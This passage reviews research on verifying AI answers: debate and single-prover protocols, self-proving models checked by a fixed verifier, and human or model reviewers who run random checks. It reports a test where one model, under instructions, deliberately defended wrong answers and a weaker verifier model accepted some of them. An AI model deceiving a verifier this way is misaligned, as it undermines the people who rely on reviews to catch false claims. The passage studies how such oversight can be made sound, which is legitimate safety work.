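Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise accept that two already misaligned models could collude. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore return to a single prover and put conditions on the problem instead of on the models.

Their main condition is robustness. A computation that uses many human judgments is 5 percent robust if changing up to 5 percent of them never changes the result. To get a false result accepted, the prover then has to misreport more than 5 percent of the judgments. Their simplest protocol works as follows:

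1. The prover lists every question and every judgment, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
2. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that these judgments lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and compares them with real human judgments.

Sixty checks catch such a prover with at least 95 percent probability, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. This version is sound only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Others are sound against any prover but need more rounds.

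Robustness is a hard condition to meet. Chen, Kalai and Xi give the example of a long legal contract, which a single bad clause makes unacceptable. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers but doesn't make a long contract robust. If three people judge each of 100 clauses, changing two of the 300 answers can still reverse the verdict.

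Their other result needs only one query and no robustness, but it assumes that the black box is a low-degree polynomial. Two different such polynomials agree at few points, so one random comparison will very probably expose a lie. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no reason to think human judgment has it. Neither result comes with experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this work and doubly efficient debate also define correctness by human judgment.

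### How fragile an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) brought the opponent back with a simpler job than the estimator's. The first debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The second either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or picks one of the smaller claims to examine further.

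Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field are correct and support it, and a dishonest debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the debater has misreported at least one sixth of the papers. An opponent who checks one of the claimed two thirds at random will therefore pick a misreported paper with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one quarter. If the debater had instead claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could change the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

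Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case. If the debate goes through *d* levels of smaller claims, the opponent catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is 1 in 64, so repeating the debate about 190 times catches a liar 95 percent of the time. If each claim rests on 99 papers or smaller claims, checking everything at the lowest level would take 970,299 judgments.

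The protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for every question. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so neither has to adapt its strategy to its opponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though their results are theoretical.

They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can access human judgment only through queries. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, and the opponent's chance of picking the one false step is 1 percent, no better than a random check. If every other argument for the claim is at least as fragile, any protocol will need on the order of 100 queries to find the flaw. Using fewer queries would require some known structure in the judgments themselves, like the polynomials in the work of Chen, Kalai and Xi.

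## Verifiers that are not trained: fixed checks and human reviewers

Arithmetic has a lot of known structure, so a person can write a rule for checking an arithmetic problem and prove that no prover can fool it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues kept such a rule fixed and trained only the prover. (The work was published at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.) They call a model that learns to convince a fixed verifier "self-proving". Nobody has to train a sneaky prover or attack the verifier afterwards, because a mathematical proof already covers every attack.

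### Proving a greatest common divisor

Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, it is 53. The prover sends its answer *y* along with two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, which may be negative. The verifier accepts if *y* passes two tests:

- *y* divides both 212 and 159.
- 212*a* + 159*b* = *y*.

An honest prover can send *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, since 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier confirms this and checks that 212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53.

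The rule works because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 212*a* + 159*b*. If that sum equals *y*, the greatest common divisor must divide *y*, so *y* is at least as large as the greatest common divisor. But *y* divides both numbers, so it can't be larger either. Each test is needed to exclude some wrong answers:

| Claimed answer | Does it divide both numbers? | Do suitable *a* and *b* exist? |
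|---|---|---|
| 53 | Yes | Yes, 1 and −1 |
| 1 | Yes | No, because every such sum is a multiple of 53 |
| 106 | No | Yes, 2 and −2 |
| 51 | No | No |

The verifier needs only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions. Its soundness error is zero, even against a prover with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code.

### Training a prover for a fixed verifier

Amit and colleagues measure a model's verifiability, which is how often it gives an answer and then convinces the verifier that the answer is right. If a model's verifiability is β and the verifier's soundness error is *s*, the model is right at least β − *s* of the time. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high verifiability, because a model can be right without being able to prove it.

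They propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce conversations that the verifier accepted, including the answer and the proof. Researchers can generate these conversations by running an honest prover if it finishes in a reasonable time, as in the doubly efficient proofs that Chen and colleagues also use. Otherwise they can sometimes start with the proof and work backwards to the question. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051 and a proof that it is composite, without any factoring. But questions made this way may differ from the ones users ask, and the model may learn patterns specific to the program that generated them.

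Transcript learning also trains the model to match a specific example, even when the verifier would accept other answers. For 212 and 159, the numbers 4 and −5 would work as well as 1 and −1, because 848 − 795 = 53. A model that sends 4 and −5 convinces the verifier but doesn't match the example. The chance of matching the example is therefore a lower bound on verifiability, and transcript learning improves verifiability by raising that bound.

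The other method is reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model writes its own answer and proof, the researchers run the verifier on them, and training reinforces only what the verifier accepts. This method needs no example proofs, and it gives 4 and −5 full credit. But a model that never produces a valid proof has nothing to learn from, so Amit and colleagues start with transcript learning and then switch to this method.

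They also proved that transcript learning reaches any achievable level of verifiability if it has enough examples. Their bound on the number of examples grows with the square of the proof's length, so halving the length cuts the bound to a quarter. The result assumes that the training objective has no local peaks lower than its highest one, which generally isn't true of neural networks.

### Right answers without valid proofs

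Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not tested |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

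After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer without a valid proof on 38.5 percent of the pairs. A user who relies on the verifier has to throw those right answers away, but doing so never leads the user to accept a wrong one.

A proof can be much harder to find than the answer. The greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 is 1, which is easy to guess because many pairs of numbers have no larger common divisor. The proof is −11 and 13, which is hard to guess. The usual way to find it is Euclid's algorithm, which keeps taking remainders and records how each one is made from the original numbers:

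- 7 = 46 − 39
- 4 = 39 − 5 × 7 = −5 × 46 + 6 × 39
- 3 = 7 − 4 = 6 × 46 − 7 × 39
- 1 = 4 − 3 = −11 × 46 + 13 × 39

In the version with intermediate steps, the model learned to write the first few steps before its proof. A simple program then removed these steps, so the verifier received only the proof. This resembles the hidden scratch space that might have helped the prover in Kim and Lee's experiments. The models also proved some answers that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned more than how to copy out the algorithm.

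The single run with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The paper gives starting points of 40 and 48 percent in different places, and the table row above the verifier feedback run has 60.3 percent, so the feedback could have added anywhere from about 18 to 39 points.

Euclid's algorithm finds a greatest common divisor almost instantly, so the task doesn't require a neural network. The experiment shows only that a network can learn to satisfy a fixed verifier. But with this verifier, unlike a learned one, the user can safely ask again after a rejection, because its soundness error is zero and a wrong answer can't pass however many attempts are made.

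### The price of a fixed rule

A fixed verifier requires an existing proof system for the task. Shamir's theorem provides one for every problem in PSPACE, but somebody must first state the problem in exact mathematical terms. It doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a summary is fair or a business plan is sensible. The methods that Amit and colleagues tested also require a separately trained model for each task.

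One verifier for a formal language such as Lean can check proofs in a wide range of mathematics. Amit and colleagues point out that earlier systems for writing formal proofs fit their definition of a self-proving model. But the formal statement may not match the claim people care about, as the dispute over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof showed.

Amit and colleagues also regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their feedback method. The comparison is fair for the training itself, but the "verifier" is often a program that compares the final answer with a known one, like the program used to train OpenAI's baseline. A user with a new question has no known answer to give that program, so the guarantee doesn't cover answers the model gives after training.

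### When a person does the checking

A fixed rule can also fail if the person applying it makes mistakes. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse a review in which a person questions a model and accepts its claim once enough checks have passed.

The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that each speaker is available and that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser will find the conflict when they pick the requirement about simultaneous sessions, whatever explanation the model gives.

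It is harder to decide when to accept. The analysis needs three numbers for each check:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, whatever the model answers. With *J* requirements on the list and at least one conflict, *q* is 1 − 1/*J*.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model gives the person what the check requires.

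Zhang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every mistake the person makes lets a false claim pass. The chance that a false claim passes a check is then at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), which they call *q̄*.

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by *q̄*, and a failed check sets it to zero. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level δ, the person accepts the claim only when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5 percent risk. If time runs out before then, the person rejects the claim.

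This gives two guarantees:

- Soundness: the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses.
- Completeness: if the claim is true, the model is honest and the score can reach 1/δ in time, the chance of acceptance is at least *a* × *c* multiplied together over all the rounds needed.

The soundness guarantee holds because the score of a false claim does not rise on average. Each check multiplies it by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise sets it to zero. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one coin and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. The person can therefore look at the score after every check and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

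The guarantees don't assume the rounds are independent, but *q*, *c* and *a* must hold after every possible conversation. This is especially demanding for *c*, because a dishonest model might give accurate entries in a confusing layout so that the person misreads them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over people or tasks doesn't establish such a bound.

### More checks, more mistakes

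If each random check exposes a false claim with probability 1/10, 29 checks are enough to bring false acceptance below 5 percent. A false claim passes 28 checks with probability 0.9²⁸, or 5.2 percent, and 29 checks with probability 4.7 percent.

But a true claim also has to pass all 29 checks. Suppose the model always answers properly, the person handles each check of a true claim correctly 99 percent of the time, and every mistake causes a rejection. The person then accepts the claim with probability 0.99²⁹, or about 75 percent.

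This calculation ignores mistakes that let a false claim pass. Including them, with the same 99 percent reliability, raises *q̄* from 0.9 to 0.901 and the risk after 29 checks from 4.7 to 4.9 percent, so 29 checks are still enough. A less reliable person needs slightly more checks, but the effect on true claims is much larger:

| Checks the person carries out correctly | Checks needed | Bound on accepting a false claim | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
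|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 4.7% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 29 | 4.7% | 97% |
| 99% | 29 | 4.9% | 75% |
| 95% | 31 | 4.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 32 | 4.9% | 3% |

The soundness target therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the completeness target sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no number of checks meets both targets. In this example, a person must do more than 99.6 percent of the checks correctly to accept at least 90 percent of true claims.

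With stronger checks, a much wider range of review lengths works. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a false claim passes a correct check only 20 percent of the time, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5 percent and falls slightly each round. Any review of 2 to 11 checks then accepts less than 10 percent of false claims and at least 80 percent of true ones.

At the other extreme, if a schedule has 100 requirements and only one fails, a random check finds the failure 1 percent of the time, much like a spot check on a long argument with one bad step. A person who is 90 percent reliable would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk below 5 percent. Going through the list once would make more sense, since random picks often repeat requirements. But a full pass still takes 100 checks, and the person has to do them all correctly.

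A person may also want to follow up on something suspicious instead of picking at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this if each round has a fixed chance of being a random check and the model can't tell which kind of question it is answering. The score then counts only the evidence that the random checks guarantee. If one round in five is random, the number of checks rises from 332 to 1,663. Follow-up questions may well find the conflict sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

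### When small checks beat one large one

A person could instead check the whole claim at once. Such a check may be exact, meaning that it always exposes a false claim when done properly, but it may also be so long that the person often makes mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. To test a claim that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the person can use a shortcut called Freivalds' check. They pick a random list *t* of zeros and ones, multiply *B* by *t*, multiply *A* by the result, and compare the final product with *C* times *t*.

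Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), but suppose the model claims that the last number is 5. There are four possible lists:

| *t* | *A* times (*B* times *t*) | *C* times *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (3, 7) | (3, 7) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (5, 11) | (5, 12) | Fail |

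Half the lists expose the error. At least half do for matrices of any size, so a false product passes five correctly performed checks with probability at most 1/32. The person doesn't need to know where the error might be.

For the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues set targets of at most 5 percent false acceptance and at least 90 percent true acceptance. They assumed that one full multiplication takes as much human effort as five small checks.

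| Review | Bound on accepting a false claim | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact check | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The exact check fails because one mistake by the person can let a false claim through. A false claim has to pass all five small checks, so its chance of being accepted is the product of its chances of passing each one. With four small checks, the risk of accepting a false claim would still be 6.5 percent, and six would reject too many true claims.

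Splitting a review into small checks leaves less effort for each one and gives a true claim more chances to fail. Small checks are therefore better than one large check only if each is easier by enough to make up for both drawbacks. In this example, whether they are better depends on the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication for a person. If the multiplication were half as hard as assumed, the exact check would meet both targets, with bounds of 3.4 and 96.6 percent. Nobody has measured the real difficulty, so the example shows only that small checks can be better.

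### Simulations without people

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a protocol in which a prover answers a multiple-choice question and gives three to five smaller claims that support the answer, along with brief reasoning. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest part, and the prover may defend its answer or change it. In the experiments, the verifier was a second language model, and no person took part. The researchers treat an answer as trustworthy only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it, because a change under pressure suggests that the prover was unsure.

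They used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer without a change:

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
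| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 59% |

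On GPQA Diamond, the verifier's acceptance helped identify right answers for the first two pairs. It added little for the Gemini pair, because 91 percent of the answers the verifier didn't accept were also right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check hard claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

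In the deception tests described earlier, which used the GPQA Diamond questions, Haiku accepted 6 percent of Sonnet's deliberately wrong answers under one set of instructions to Sonnet and 9 percent under another. This difference could easily be chance. Sonnet kept its answer throughout in all 30 accepted cases, so the "accepted without change" signal would have marked them all as trustworthy.

Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes more often (15 percent) than its deliberate ones. This may also be chance, since Haiku accepted only seven honest mistakes, but the difficulty of the questions could explain it. In the deception test, Sonnet defended wrong answers to every question, including easy ones that Haiku could answer itself, whereas its honest mistakes were probably on hard questions. The low rates for deliberate deception may therefore understate how often Haiku would be fooled on hard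 questions, where a user most needs help. Nobody repeated the deception test on Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku accepted a third of the honest mistakes.

These experiments don't test the two guarantees either. The model verifier ran no checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, kept no score, and could accept an answer without asking anything. The experiments also don't estimate *c* for people. OpenAI's 45-second study measured people's average accuracy on whole solutions, but the theorems require a bound on single checks.

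Zhang and colleagues propose a study that would give people the same claims and the same total time under three conditions: one large check, small checks with all the evidence provided, and small checks with evidence on request. Comparing the first two would show whether splitting the review helps, and comparing the last two would show whether questioning the model helps.

### A bound for each claim or an average over many

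Most results for trained verifiers are averages over a set of test questions. Zhang and colleagues instead bound the risk for each false claim separately. The difference matters even when the averages are equal. Suppose a learned verifier always accepts 50 of 1,000 false claims and rejects the rest, while a review with random checks accepts each false claim with probability 5 percent. Both accept 5 percent of the false claims on average, but only the review keeps the risk for every claim at 5 percent.

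| | Learned verifier | Random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance of false claims | 5% | 5% |
| Acceptance of the claim that does best | 100% | 5% |
| Chance that this claim passes two separate reviews | 100% | 0.25% |

Against the random checks, no false claim works better than any other, so searching for a weak spot gains the prover nothing.

The bound for each claim comes from the structure of the task, such as a complete list of requirements, and needs no labelled examples. Anyone with labelled examples can estimate the average for almost any task, but it may no longer hold if the questions or the prover change. Amit and colleagues use both measures. Their verifier's soundness holds for every question, while the model's ability to prove its answers is an average over a chosen set of questions.

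A per-claim bound limits the risk of accepting a false claim in a single review, so trying again after a rejection adds risk here too. If the risk is 5 percent per review, 14 reviews could give the model a better than even chance of getting something false accepted.

The bound also doesn't determine what share of accepted answers are right, because that depends in part on how often the model is right before review. If a review accepts 75 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, and the model is right 90 percent of the time, fewer than 1 in 100 accepted claims are false. If the model is right only 19 percent of the time, as Sonnet was in its first answers on Humanity's Last Exam, about 22 in 100 are false. A user who wants to know how far to trust an accepted answer therefore still needs an average accuracy measured on questions like their own.
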